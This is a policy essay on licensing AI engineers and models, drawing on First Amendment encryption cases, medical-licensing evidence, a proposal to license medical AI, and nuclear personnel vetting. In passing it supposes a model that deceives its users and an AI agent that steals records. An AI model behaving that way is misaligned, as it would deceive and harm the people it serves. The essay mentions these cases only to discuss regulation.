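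Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, but thought most people who export encryption code want to supply a tool for keeping messages secret. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own research, without striking them down for everyone. His objection is reasonable, and it would be stronger for AI models, since millions of people use them and very few study their weights.

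### Karn, Junger and Corley

Other judges saw encryption code differently. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption programs. The department let him export the book but not a floppy disk with the same code. In 1996, a federal judge in Washington assumed that the code was speech but still ruled against Karn, because the government restricted the disk for what it could do, not for the ideas on it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the Commerce Department took over the export rules.

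Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish programs for a course on computers and the law. The government again allowed printed material and restricted the software. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people usually export encryption code to transfer a function, not to communicate. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it also said courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. It sent the case back to the trial court because the export rules had just changed.

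Junger's victory therefore settled less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. If the law has some other aim and burdens speech incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The government must then show that the law serves an important interest and restricts speech no more than necessary, and it often wins.

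In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley under a copyright law because his hacker magazine had published a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit held that the program was speech, but upheld an order that barred Corley from posting it or linking to it, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

Congress wrote the ban that Corley faced, and a judge enforced it after a trial, whereas the officials Bernstein faced could refuse permission for almost any reason. The government may therefore find it easier to defend a clear ban on publishing a certain kind of dangerous code than a flexible licence, even though the licence would let more people publish. Fletcher cited a Supreme Court ruling to much the same effect.

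### The hydrogen bomb article

Courts can uphold a prior restraint if publication would cause a national disaster. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, two Supreme Court justices wrote that the government must prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government didn't claim that Snuffle met this standard.

The government made such a claim successfully in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish his article. The law on nuclear secrets covered the information even though Morland had never had access to classified documents. In March, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might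 help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster.

In September, a newspaper in Madison published a letter from another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, which ended the order after about six months. The magazine printed the article in November.

The case is the closest precedent for classifying AI research. Congress could pass a similar law on the most important training methods, and a judge might accept it if the government showed that a particular paper would let someone build a dangerous system. That would be hard to show for most papers, because the reader would still need chips, data and months of work. The government would have a stronger case for restricting detailed instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible. Mark and Scher studied how courts might treat licences for AI models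 and restrictions on AI research, and concluded that such rules are possible but need careful drafting to survive legal challenges.

### What no court has settled

The Supreme Court never heard any of the encryption cases. No appellate ruling now in force bars the government from requiring a licence to export source code. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion, the Sixth Circuit decided only that such code has some protection, and Patel never ruled on the regulations that replaced the old ones.

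Courts have also avoided deciding whether files that people use to make dangerous things are protected speech. In 2016, the Fifth Circuit refused to stop the State Department from restricting online designs for 3D-printed guns while a publisher's lawsuit continued. The majority thought the possible harm to national security outweighed the harm to the publisher, and it didn't decide the speech question.

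### Are model weights speech?

Rozenshtein thinks that model weights generally aren't speech. He compares a toy model's source code with its weights. Someone who knows the basics of Python, a programming language, can quickly understand the code, but even an expert would see only a list of numbers in the weights, and real models have billions of these numbers. Researchers can find out what the weights do only by running the model or analysing it with other software. He therefore considers weights closer to object code than to source code, since their main use is to tell a machine what to do.

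Supporters of open models could reply that weights are speech because people learn a lot from them. Rozenshtein answers with an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to let someone take it apart, but that doesn't make padlocks speech, because almost any object would then qualify.

Civil-liberties groups and open-source developers take the opposite view. In 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to the US government that relied on the encryption cases and warned that export controls on published weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue" (quoted in Rozenshtein). Fletcher's reasoning helps them in one respect, because she valued source code partly for letting other experts test an idea. AI researchers publish weights for the same reason. If a paper claims that a model deceives its users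 under certain conditions, other researchers often need the model to check the claim.

Rozenshtein's argument seems more likely to succeed for the weights of a large commercial model, which most people download to use. A small model that a researcher publishes alongside a paper is a harder case. Rozenshtein accepts that publishing weights could sometimes be protected, for example as a protest against AI regulation, but expects the government to win such cases if it has an important reason for the restriction that is unrelated to the message.

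The government might have to justify its rule even if model weights get only the protection that Corley's program got. A ban on publishing any model trained with more than 10^25 operations would cover many harmless models, so a court might find it broader than necessary. A ban limited to models that, in testing, gave novices substantial help with biological weapons would be easier to defend. The government would also struggle to show that its ban did any good if people could already download an equally capable model from abroad.

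Users may have rights of their own. Rozenshtein compares AI models to video games, which the government generally can't ban for their content, even if the object code on the disc isn't speech. But most people don't need the weights, because they use models that run on the developer's servers. An order to switch off a hosted model, such as the US order of June 2026, therefore affects them much more directly than a rule on weights does, whether or not a statute authorises the order.

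Developers have begun to challenge state limits on what AI may do under the First Amendment. In July 2026, xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which people use to make fake nude images of others. Masnick and Gellis's *strict scrutiny* collects commentary on the case, including Masnick's view that the technology is bad but the law is far too broad. The dispute suggests that a law's wording matters even when almost everyone agrees about the harm.

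### Rules that never touch publication

Many capability-targeted rules don't restrict publishing. Export controls on chips cover physical goods, and a duty to protect weights from theft doesn't stop the developer from releasing them. Whether a permit for a large training run restricts publishing is less clear. Fletcher distinguished the encryption licence from an ordinary building permit. Officials could occasionally misuse a building permit against a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but such permits give them little regular control over speech. A training permit based on electricity use and computing power looks fairly similar to a building permit.

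A developer could argue that a language model is a machine for producing text, so a permit required only for AI training is like a special permit for printing presses. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press. The comparison is weaker if the permit depends on the danger of cyberattacks or loss of control and gives officials no say over the opinions a model may express.

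A permit could also include the safeguards that the encryption rules lacked. Congress could list the tests a model must pass, give the agency 60 days to decide and let the developer appeal to a court. The standard would be difficult to write, because requiring only that a model be "safe" would give officials almost as much freedom as the encryption regulators had, while exact scores could be out of date within a year. Congress might let the agency update the tests through public rulemaking, as long as each applicant knew in advance which version applied.

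### The right to license people

The law on licensing people is much older. Frank Dent had practised medicine in West Virginia since 1876. An 1882 state law required doctors to have either a degree from a reputable college, ten years of practice in the state, or a pass in an exam. The state board rejected Dent's degree, and a court fined him $50 for practising anyway. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It held that a state may demand qualifications if they relate to the profession and people can attain them through reasonable study.

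An exam for engineers who approve frontier training runs should easily meet that test. A rule that admitted only people with five years' experience at a leading AI company would be more open to legal challenge, because very few people could get that experience and the companies would decide who did. The Court has also limited the grounds on which a state may exclude someone from a profession. In 1957, it ruled that New Mexico could not stop a man from becoming a lawyer on the grounds that he had once been a Communist, and in 1973 it struck down Connecticut's rule that lawyers must be citizens. The federal government has more freedom to treat foreigners differently, so a nationality rule for AI staff would be more likely to survive a challenge if it were in federal law rather than California law.

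### What a licence lets the state control

Some lower courts had given the speech of licensed professionals less protection than other speech, but the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court held that this probably violated the First Amendment. It recognised that a state may require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, and may regulate their conduct even if this incidentally affects what they say.

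The exception for factual disclosures also matters for AI companies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because this probably compelled them to take positions on controversial questions. A duty to publish an opinion on whether a model could cause a catastrophe is easier to challenge than a duty to report that the model broke into another company's database, which looks factual. Rules on companies therefore raise their own First Amendment problem, even when they require only transparency.

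The latest ruling on professional speech is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged a state ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. She treated clients only by talking with them. The law allowed her to support a young client's gender transition but not to help a client who wanted to reverse one, and the state could fine her or take away her licence. Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment, even though the treatment consisted of words.

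The Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that calling speech treatment does not make it conduct, and that Colorado was favouring one viewpoint over another. He reasoned that states have traditionally used licences to check qualifications, which gives them no general right to dictate a professional's opinions. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that states have long regulated medical care and that some care consists of speech. *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, a commentary in Bloomberg Government, argues that the decision greatly reduces professions' power to set standards for what their members say.

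The ruling creates a problem for Sharma, who wants to model standards for AI engineers on the psychiatric profession's diagnostic manual. Gorsuch used the manual's 1952 edition, which classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, as a warning. Under Colorado's reasoning, a state could then have punished counsellors for telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. A board could still discipline an AI engineer for training a model in a badly isolated system, because that is conduct, but it probably couldn't punish her for telling a client that a popular safety method doesn't work.

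Malpractice law is less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Gorsuch distinguished it from Colorado's ban because a patient who sues must prove that the professional's breach of duty caused an injury. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a rule about the content of professional advice would raise a harder question if it didn't favour either side of a debate. The Court left that question open, and a ban on explaining to anyone how to remove a model's safeguards might raise it.

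### Challenges to the licence itself

Some litigants now want courts to go further and strike down licensing wherever a job consists mainly of speech. Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy without a license?* (2026) describes the case of Elizabeth Brokamp, a therapist who wanted to keep treating clients in New York and Washington, D.C. by video without a licence in either place. She lost in New York but won in a federal trial court in Washington, and the city has appealed.

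Doctors have had less success. Two specialists and several patients challenged New Jersey's rule that doctors must hold a state licence to treat people there by video. Writing for the Third Circuit, Hardiman (2026) accepted that the doctors' advice was speech. Stainton's *Out-of-state doctors need NJ license to treat residents here via telehealth* reports that the court still upheld the rule in August, finding that it did not substantially burden doctors. An AI engineer would have a weaker claim than the doctors or Brokamp, since training and running a model involve much more than giving advice.

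A licensing board may even have some control over what engineers learn. California requires doctors to take 50 hours of approved courses every two years, and since 2022 those courses have had to discuss implicit bias. The Ninth Circuit held that the course content was government speech, so private instructors had no First Amendment claim. In November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented in *Khatibi v. Yip* (Thomas, 2026), joined by Justice Samuel Alito, and Justice Neil Gorsuch would also have heard the case. For now, California could probably require courses for licensed AI engineers to cover catastrophic risk, but three justices have shown interest in reconsidering that kind of rule.

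### Where the advantage of licensing people ends

Rules about who may do a job are easier to defend in court than rules about who may publish code. A state could rely on 137 years of precedent if it required certain AI engineers to pass an exam. A government that required a licence to publish source code would have to explain why its rule was better than the encryption rules. Courts reviewing a rule on model weights would face a question that the encryption cases left open.

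The advantage is greatest when people agree to restrictions in return for access to government secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review his contract required. In 1980, the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. In 1988, the Court held that a federal appeals board could not review the reasons for refusing a security clearance. Officials can therefore have the kind of discretion over an insider that Fletcher would not allow them over an outsider's source code, which makes vetting legally secure even where it is unfair.

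Government contractors with clearances sign similar agreements. It is much less certain that Congress could impose one on every employee of a private AI company, including people who never see a government secret. These employees would give up the right to publish their own company's research and get nothing from the government in return.

The advantage also disappears if a licence for people becomes a licence to publish. If a law allowed only licensed engineers to post AI source code, a student who wanted to share a program would be in much the same position as Bernstein, and the court would ask the same questions about discretion, deadlines and appeals. Sharma avoids most of this problem by exempting academic and open-source work. But she also gives the example of a profession that forbids its members to publish the weights of highly capable models, and the legality of that rule would still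 depend on whether weights are speech. If they are, the government couldn't avoid the First Amendment by threatening the engineer's licence instead of banning publication.

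## Does licensing individuals protect the public? The medical record

Courts let states license doctors because they accept that licensing helps protect patients. Sharma's plan to license AI engineers depends on the same belief and takes much of its design from medical licensing. Researchers have tested this belief fairly often, with mixed results.

### How medical licensing works

A future doctor in the United States passes through several checks before treating patients alone, and the state keeps some control afterwards.

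| Step | What happens | What it should prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accredited degree | The student completes a course that meets national standards | Doctors who never learned the basics |
| Examination | The candidate passes the three-part US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) | Graduates who learned too little, whatever their school |
| Supervised training | Senior doctors watch the new doctor treat patients | People who know the facts but can't apply them |
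| State board | Officials check the applicant's qualifications and record, then issue a licence | Fraud, and doctors who lost a licence elsewhere |
| Complaint | Patients, hospitals and others report problems to the board | Dangerous doctors whom nobody notices |
| Discipline | The board warns, retrains, restricts or removes the doctor | Repeated harm |

*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) describes the last two steps, which are much the same in Canada. The board investigates every written complaint. Staff collect both sides' accounts, discard frivolous complaints and try to settle minor ones informally. A committee deals with the rest, usually through education, a caution or a warning. Only the most serious complaints, and all those about sexual misconduct, go to a formal hearing, where the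 doctor can lose their licence.

Medical boards can investigate a doctor without a patient complaint. Some open an investigation once a doctor has settled a certain number of malpractice claims within a set period, according to *About Physician Discipline*, a guide from the Federation of State Medical Boards. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* counts 3,938 new cases, a record for the board and about six for every 100 people it licenses.

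### Rules on who may practise

The best evidence that licensing saves lives comes from midwifery in the early twentieth century. In 1900, only eight states required midwives to have a licence, but others later followed. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) used yearly figures from 1900 to 1940 to compare the change in deaths from pregnancy and childbirth in states that introduced a licence with the change over the same years in states that didn't. They allowed for differences in things like the number of doctors, the quality of water and milk, and the rules for physicians.

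Licensing midwives cut maternal deaths by 7–8%. Maternal deaths averaged 648 per 100,000 births, so this meant about 50 fewer deaths per 100,000. The effect on midwives' own patients was probably larger. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, and if the whole improvement came from those births, deaths among these mothers fell by about 18%.

Deaths didn't start to fall in the year before a licensing law took effect, which suggests that the states adopting licensing weren't already improving. The laws also didn't coincide with fewer deaths from tetanus or from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, and greater care about hygiene would be expected to reduce those deaths too. The test was also unusually clean because most women gave birth at home with one attendant, who was responsible for everything.

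Studies of stricter rules in fields that already had licences are much less encouraging. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, compared the teeth of Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. They rated a state as strict if fewer than 80% of candidates passed its dental exam and it made dentists from other states qualify again. The recruits from strict states had no better teeth. But moving from the loosest rules to the strictest raised dental prices by 14–16%, according to NBER's *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997). Dentists in strict states also earned about 10% more. The recruits were young and fairly healthy, so the study can't show much about difficult dental work.

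Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, can treat patients without a doctor's supervision in some states but not in others. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) used insurance claims to compare the two groups of states. Tighter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3–16%, and the researchers found no sign of better care in infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Both are crude measures, since a routine check-up rarely affects whether a baby survives. A later study, *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health*, used parents' reports and found that parents rated their children's health higher after a state let nurse practitioners work independently.

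These results can be reconciled. As Anderson and colleagues point out, the midwife laws set a minimum standard where there had been none, while the other studies compare stricter and looser versions of a system that already kept most unqualified people out. This difference suggests that the basic requirement provides most of the benefit, and that later additions mostly raise prices. Not all the midwife laws were demanding. Mississippi required no exam and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, while California required both a diploma and an exam.

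Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model today, so in this respect AI engineers are closer to midwives in 1900 than to modern dentists. If a legislature created a licence, the medical record would support keeping the requirements few and basic, and being very wary if the profession later asked to add more.

### What an exam score predicts

An exam is useful as a filter only if people who do badly on it later do worse work. Tamblyn and colleagues followed all 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. Candidates in this exam meet a series of people trained to act as patients. One might refuse treatment for a terminal illness, and examiners grade how the candidate handles the conversation.

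By 2005, patients had filed 1,116 complaints against these doctors. Regulators judged 696 of them valid, or about 3.1 valid complaints per 100 doctors a year. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication (roughly the gap between a strong candidate and a weak one) had a 38% higher rate of valid complaints. But communication scores in the bottom quarter explained only about 9% of complaints beyond what the written exam already predicted.

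Norcini and colleagues linked doctors' scores on the USMLE, the US medical licensing exam, to 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania between 2017 and 2019, for conditions such as heart failure, pneumonia and stroke. When a doctor's average score was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a patient would die in hospital were about 5.5% lower.

Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the data with a method that accounts for which patients shared a doctor and which doctors shared a hospital. They estimated the reduction in deaths at 6%, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 11%. About 27 in every 1,000 patients in the study died, and a 6% reduction would lower that to about 25. The body that develops the exam carried out the study and has an obvious interest in the result, although the result is close to the earlier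 one.

None of this shows that studying for the exam makes anyone a better doctor, since high scorers may just be more able or more diligent. That hardly matters to a licensing board, which only needs the exam to predict performance. A bigger limitation is that almost everyone in these studies had passed, so the researchers were comparing strong passes with weak ones. The boards' case for the exam is about people who fail and never treat a patient. Those people would probably do worse still, but the data can't show by how much.

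A candidate's background can be a misleading shortcut for judging competence. In the Pennsylvania data, patients of foreign medical graduates had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, after adjustment for other differences. The foreign graduates were a select group, since they had passed the same exams and competed for American training posts. Still, a board that preferred American degrees would have kept out some of its better doctors.

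Supervisors' ratings also predict patient complaints. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) followed 9,340 doctors and found that those rated below target for professionalism and communication in their last year of training were more likely to receive complaints in their first year of practice. An AI licence could therefore rely partly on a period of supervised work, which would be harder to cram for than an exam.

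### Dangerous doctors who keep their licences

An exam can't catch a doctor who becomes careless or starts drinking ten years later. That is the job of the disciplinary system, which is the weakest part of medical licensing.

*Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* (Oshel and Steinbrook, 2024), a report from the consumer group Public Citizen, counted the actions that clearly limited a doctor's ability to practise, such as suspensions and revocations. US boards took 1,196 of them in 2023, down from 1,493 in 2019. From 2021 to 2023, boards averaged 0.81 a year per 1,000 doctors. Ohio's board averaged 1.82 and neighbouring Indiana's averaged 0.17, a gap of almost 11 times that is unlikely to be due only to differences between the two states' doctors.

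The count comes from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that depends on boards to report their actions. It shows no serious actions by Pennsylvania's main medical board in 2023, but the Pennsylvania Department of State lists 5 revocations and 17 suspensions for that year. Some of those may have involved other professionals the board licenses, such as physician assistants, but late or missing reports seem a likelier explanation for the zero. The national total is therefore probably somewhat too low.

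Few cases before Pennsylvania's medical board lead to a doctor losing their licence, even temporarily. Between 2021 and 2025 the board opened 20,010 cases. It revoked 17 licences, suspended 102 and accepted 108 voluntary surrenders, a total of about 1% of the cases.

A low rate doesn't prove that a board is lax, since many complaints are trivial. Cases in which someone else had already identified a doctor as a problem are more revealing. Oshel and Steinbrook found 17,054 doctors whose hospital, or a similar organisation, had restricted their right to work there for more than 30 days. State boards had acted against only 51.8% of them, even counting reprimands. The boards had acted against 54.1% of the 933 doctors whose colleagues had judged them an immediate threat to health or safety.

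Malpractice payments show a similar pattern. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) found that about 1% of doctors accounted for 32% of 66,426 payments made between 2005 and 2014. Some of this reflects risky specialties, as neurosurgeons were four times as likely as psychiatrists to have another payment. But past payments predicted future ones even after adjusting for such differences. A doctor with three payments had a 24% chance of another within two years, three times the risk of a doctor with one.

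Medical boards could use malpractice payment records to step in early, yet 75% of the 9,837 doctors with five or more payments since 1990 had never faced board action. For $2.50 per doctor per year, a board can receive each new report from the data bank within 24 hours, but in 2023, 32 boards had not enrolled a single doctor. So a licensing system can have a well-tested licensing exam and still do very little about the people most likely to cause harm.

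### Boards run by the profession

Critics often blame the boards' membership. As of 2025, no US medical board had more public members than professional ones. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, examined all 1,790 occupational licensing boards in the country for *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017) and found that the law required 85% of them to have a majority of members working in the profession.

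The US Supreme Court dealt with the danger of letting practitioners control their own licensing board in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. In the 2000s, beauty salons and shops in North Carolina began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injuries. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the whiteners and their suppliers to stop, and warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. Most of the dentists on the board in those years earned money from whitening teeth themselves.

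The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of breaking antitrust law. The board replied that it was part of the state, and states are generally immune. The Court ruled against it 6–3, holding that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates gets the state's immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The ruling concerns state boards, so Congress would have to require similar supervision of the federal board that Sharma wants.

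Allensworth later observed licensing boards in Tennessee for her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025). In a Marketplace interview, *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), she describes a man who built an AI system to recognise people who shouldn't enter a school or hospital, such as known sex offenders. Tennessee's board of alarm installers decided this was close enough to installing an alarm that he needed a licence. Getting one would have taken months. Competitors caught up in that time, and he never got the business started. Allensworth thinks board members understand their trade very well but not the effects of regulating it.

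Rules that serve their supporters' interests aren't always harmful. Doctors campaigned to restrict midwives in the early twentieth century and blamed them for fatal infections, though several studies at the time found that mothers were more likely to die with a doctor than with a trained midwife. By 1940, midwives attended only 9% of births. The midwife laws served the doctors' interests but also saved lives, so a legislature can't judge a licensing proposal only by who supports it.

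Defenders of the boards mainly argue that it takes another doctor to judge whether a surgeon made an excusable mistake, and that critics' rankings of the boards are unfair. HealthLeaders reported that Humayun Chaudhry, the head of the Federation of State Medical Boards, has warned against comparing boards because their budgets, staff, legal powers and independence differ so much. A board might also punish fewer doctors because it educates them well.

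The second answer may explain part of the gap between Ohio and Indiana. It is less persuasive for doctors whose own hospitals had called them an immediate threat. If a board lacks the money or powers to deal with those doctors, licensing still doesn't protect their patients. As for expertise, Oshel and Steinbrook suggest that boards could have far fewer doctor members and hire independent doctors to advise on individual cases. That seems workable in medicine, which has hundreds of thousands of doctors to choose from, but it would be harder in AI, where most of the experts work for the companies.

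### How far the evidence carries over to AI engineers

The midwife study found a clear effect partly because one person was in charge of each birth. Results in a modern hospital are already harder to trace to an individual. Abulela and colleagues attributed about 12% of the variation in deaths to differences between hospitals and only 5% to differences between doctors. These figures come from a model that did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so some of the 12% may just reflect that some hospitals had sicker patients. Even so, the figures give little support to the idea that the individual professional matters most. Doctors are also losing some of the independence that Sharma admires, since 74% of those in the United States are now employees, according to *Advancing Medical Regulation*, an article in the boards' own journal.

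In a hospital, one doctor is formally in charge of each patient, whereas no single engineer is in charge of a frontier AI model. So if hospitals matter more than individual doctors, AI companies probably matter even more relative to individual engineers. That favours regulating companies, or licensing only the few people who sign off on major decisions.

Medical exams also depend on agreement about the right answer. The Canadian written exam has about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 clinical problems, and examiners can grade them because doctors mostly agree on how to treat common conditions. AI engineers agree on some things too, so an exam could cover how to isolate a test system from the internet, or how to keep test data out of the training set, which is the sort of basic point that developers of COVID-19 tools got wrong. But experts would disagree about whether a particular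 frontier model is safe to release, so an exam couldn't sensibly include that question.

A licensing exam also has to test knowledge that stays relevant. Scores on the Canadian exam still predicted complaints up to 12 years into a doctor's practice. Nobody had trained a large language model 12 years ago, and most technical questions from that time would be useless today. The Canadian results are somewhat encouraging, because communication was one of the skills that predicted complaints, and it goes out of date slowly. An AI board might learn more from watching a candidate tell an impatient manager that a test has failed than from asking about this year's training methods.

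Nobody could check whether a licensing exam for AI engineers worked without outcomes to compare it with. Medical researchers had 696 valid complaints in the Canadian study and 4,021 deaths in another. If AI engineers caused one serious incident a year, it would take almost seven centuries to reach 696, and by then the exam would be completely different. Near misses are more common, and a board could use them if companies reported them reliably. For catastrophes, which are the main reason to regulate frontier models, a licensing exam would have to rest on judgement rather than outcome data.

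Medical boards also rely on complaints from patients, who usually know who treated them. If an AI agent steals someone's records, the victim has no idea which engineer configured it. Colleagues would have to report the engineer, and that kind of reporting has worked poorly in medicine. Hospitals are supposed to tell the data bank when they restrict a doctor, but Oshel and Steinbrook write that some avoid this by letting the doctor resign just before an investigation starts. A "corporate shield" also keeps some malpractice payments off an individual doctor's record. An AI company that wanted to avoid publicity could easily let an engineer leave quietly for a competitor.

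Some AI work does resemble medicine in these respects. When a small team builds a program to read chest scans for one hospital, the hospital can complain, doctors can compare the results with later diagnoses, and one person could take responsibility for the whole product. Licensing these engineers might do some good. The evidence that licensing helps is weakest for people who build general-purpose frontier models.

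### Licensing the model instead

Medicine has also produced a proposal to license the AI rather than its engineers. Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra published it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, and Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarises it. The FDA currently regulates medical AI as a device. That suits a program that comes from one manufacturer and does one thing, such as picking out high-risk spots on a lung scan. A generative model can do many things, and one company may have built it, another adapted it and others added plug-ins, so it is unclear who is responsible for the result.

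Under the proposal, a model would be licensed much as doctors are. It would take a version of the national board exams for each claimed skill, then go through a "residency", a supervised trial in a hospital system with expertise in AI. A licence would specify what the model may do, for which patients and with how much supervision. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow and could switch the model off if its results were poor. The model would have to pass updated tests every year. A board could put it on probation, demand changes, or suspend or revoke its licence.

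Liability would depend on how independently the model worked. If it had a restricted licence or did high-risk work, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for its mistakes. If it worked with more autonomy, for example on lower-risk tasks, the developer would be liable. This would give developers a reason not to ask for more autonomy for a model than they can justify.

The proposal describes a rule that regulates capabilities, though it uses the vocabulary of professional licensing. The rule applies because of what a model does in a clinic, regardless of who trained it or how skilled they were. It then relies mostly on testing, monitoring and withdrawal.

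In some ways software is easier to license than people. A board can test a model every year and could run thousands of cases in an afternoon, while a doctor may go decades between serious examinations. One suspension can stop every copy of a model at once. The proposed public database of disciplined models would also improve on the National Practitioner Data Bank, which doesn't let patients look up their doctors.

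But the evidence for exams comes from human doctors. A doctor who answers hundreds of questions correctly has usually acquired judgement and diligence while learning the material, which is probably why her score helps predict how her patients do. A model may have trained on millions of similar questions and still fail with a confused patient who leaves out the main symptom. The link between doctors' USMLE scores and their patients' outcomes is therefore no reason to trust a model with the same score. A hospital trial modelled on residency would be a much better test, provided that the model doesn't change much afterwards. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would need a clear rule for when a new version has to repeat the trial.

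A fault in a popular model could simultaneously affect every hospital that uses it, whereas a bad doctor harms only her own patients. The board would then face a difficult choice, because suspending the model might leave hundreds of hospitals without a tool they depend on.

Penn LDI reports that the authors would prefer a new federal board to run the system. Alternatively, the FDA could handle approval while state medical boards handled complaints and discipline, with a federal body keeping their standards consistent. The alternative looks cheaper because the state boards already exist, but those boards took no action against three-quarters of the doctors with five or more malpractice payments. They might be much tougher on software, and not always for the patients' sake. A medical AI that works with little supervision competes with doctors, who hold most of the boards' seats, so the boards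 would have much the same conflict of interest as North Carolina's dentists had over teeth whitening.

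## Does vetting staff stop dangerous insiders? The nuclear record

Medical boards mostly worry about doctors who do their job badly, but nuclear employers also have to worry about skilled staff who mean harm and could steal bomb material or wreck a reactor. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. The United States has vetted nuclear staff since the 1940s, so its record is much longer than any AI company's.

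### From clearance to the two-person rule

A new employee first needs a security clearance. Investigators check the person's past, including any crimes, debts and foreign contacts, and officials decide whether to trust that person with secrets. People who handle nuclear weapons or bomb-grade material then need a second approval, which they can lose at any time.

In the armed forces, the second approval comes from the Personnel Reliability Program. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists the people who need it, such as those who work with the weapons or their command systems. Abrams's *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991) describes the initial screening, which includes a medical evaluation, a review of personnel files and an interview. According to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, a report by GAO, the audit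 agency of the US Congress, commanders can later suspend or remove someone for reasons including illness, unpaid debts, unexplained wealth and security violations. At the end of 2016, the programme covered 10,603 people. Another 36,464 Air Force security staff belonged to a separate programme with the same purpose.

The Energy Department, which is responsible for building and maintaining the weapons, has its own version. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), a regulation it has amended several times, requires workers to renew their certificate every year. Each renewal has four parts:

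- a supervisor reviews the worker's behaviour, looking for signs such as deceit, money trouble or unusual stress
- doctors and psychologists assess the worker's health
- managers evaluate the worker, partly through random drug and alcohol tests
- security officials review the worker's clearance

Between renewals, workers must report worrying behaviour in their colleagues and themselves. If officials have any doubt about someone, they must decide against that person.

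Civilian reactors have lighter rules. Before someone can enter the protected part of a plant unescorted, the operator checks their identity, work history, credit and criminal record, and arranges a psychological assessment. The worker must also pass a drug and alcohol test, and can face random tests afterwards.

Weapons sites also have a rule that depends much less on anyone's character. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) explains that the people responsible for a sensitive item, such as a nuclear explosive, must have a clear view of each other or of the item, so a thief would need an accomplice or an inattentive colleague.

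### Removals and failed tests

Abrams obtained the Defense Department's figures for removals from its programme between 1975 and 1990.

| Year | People in the programme | Removed that year | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

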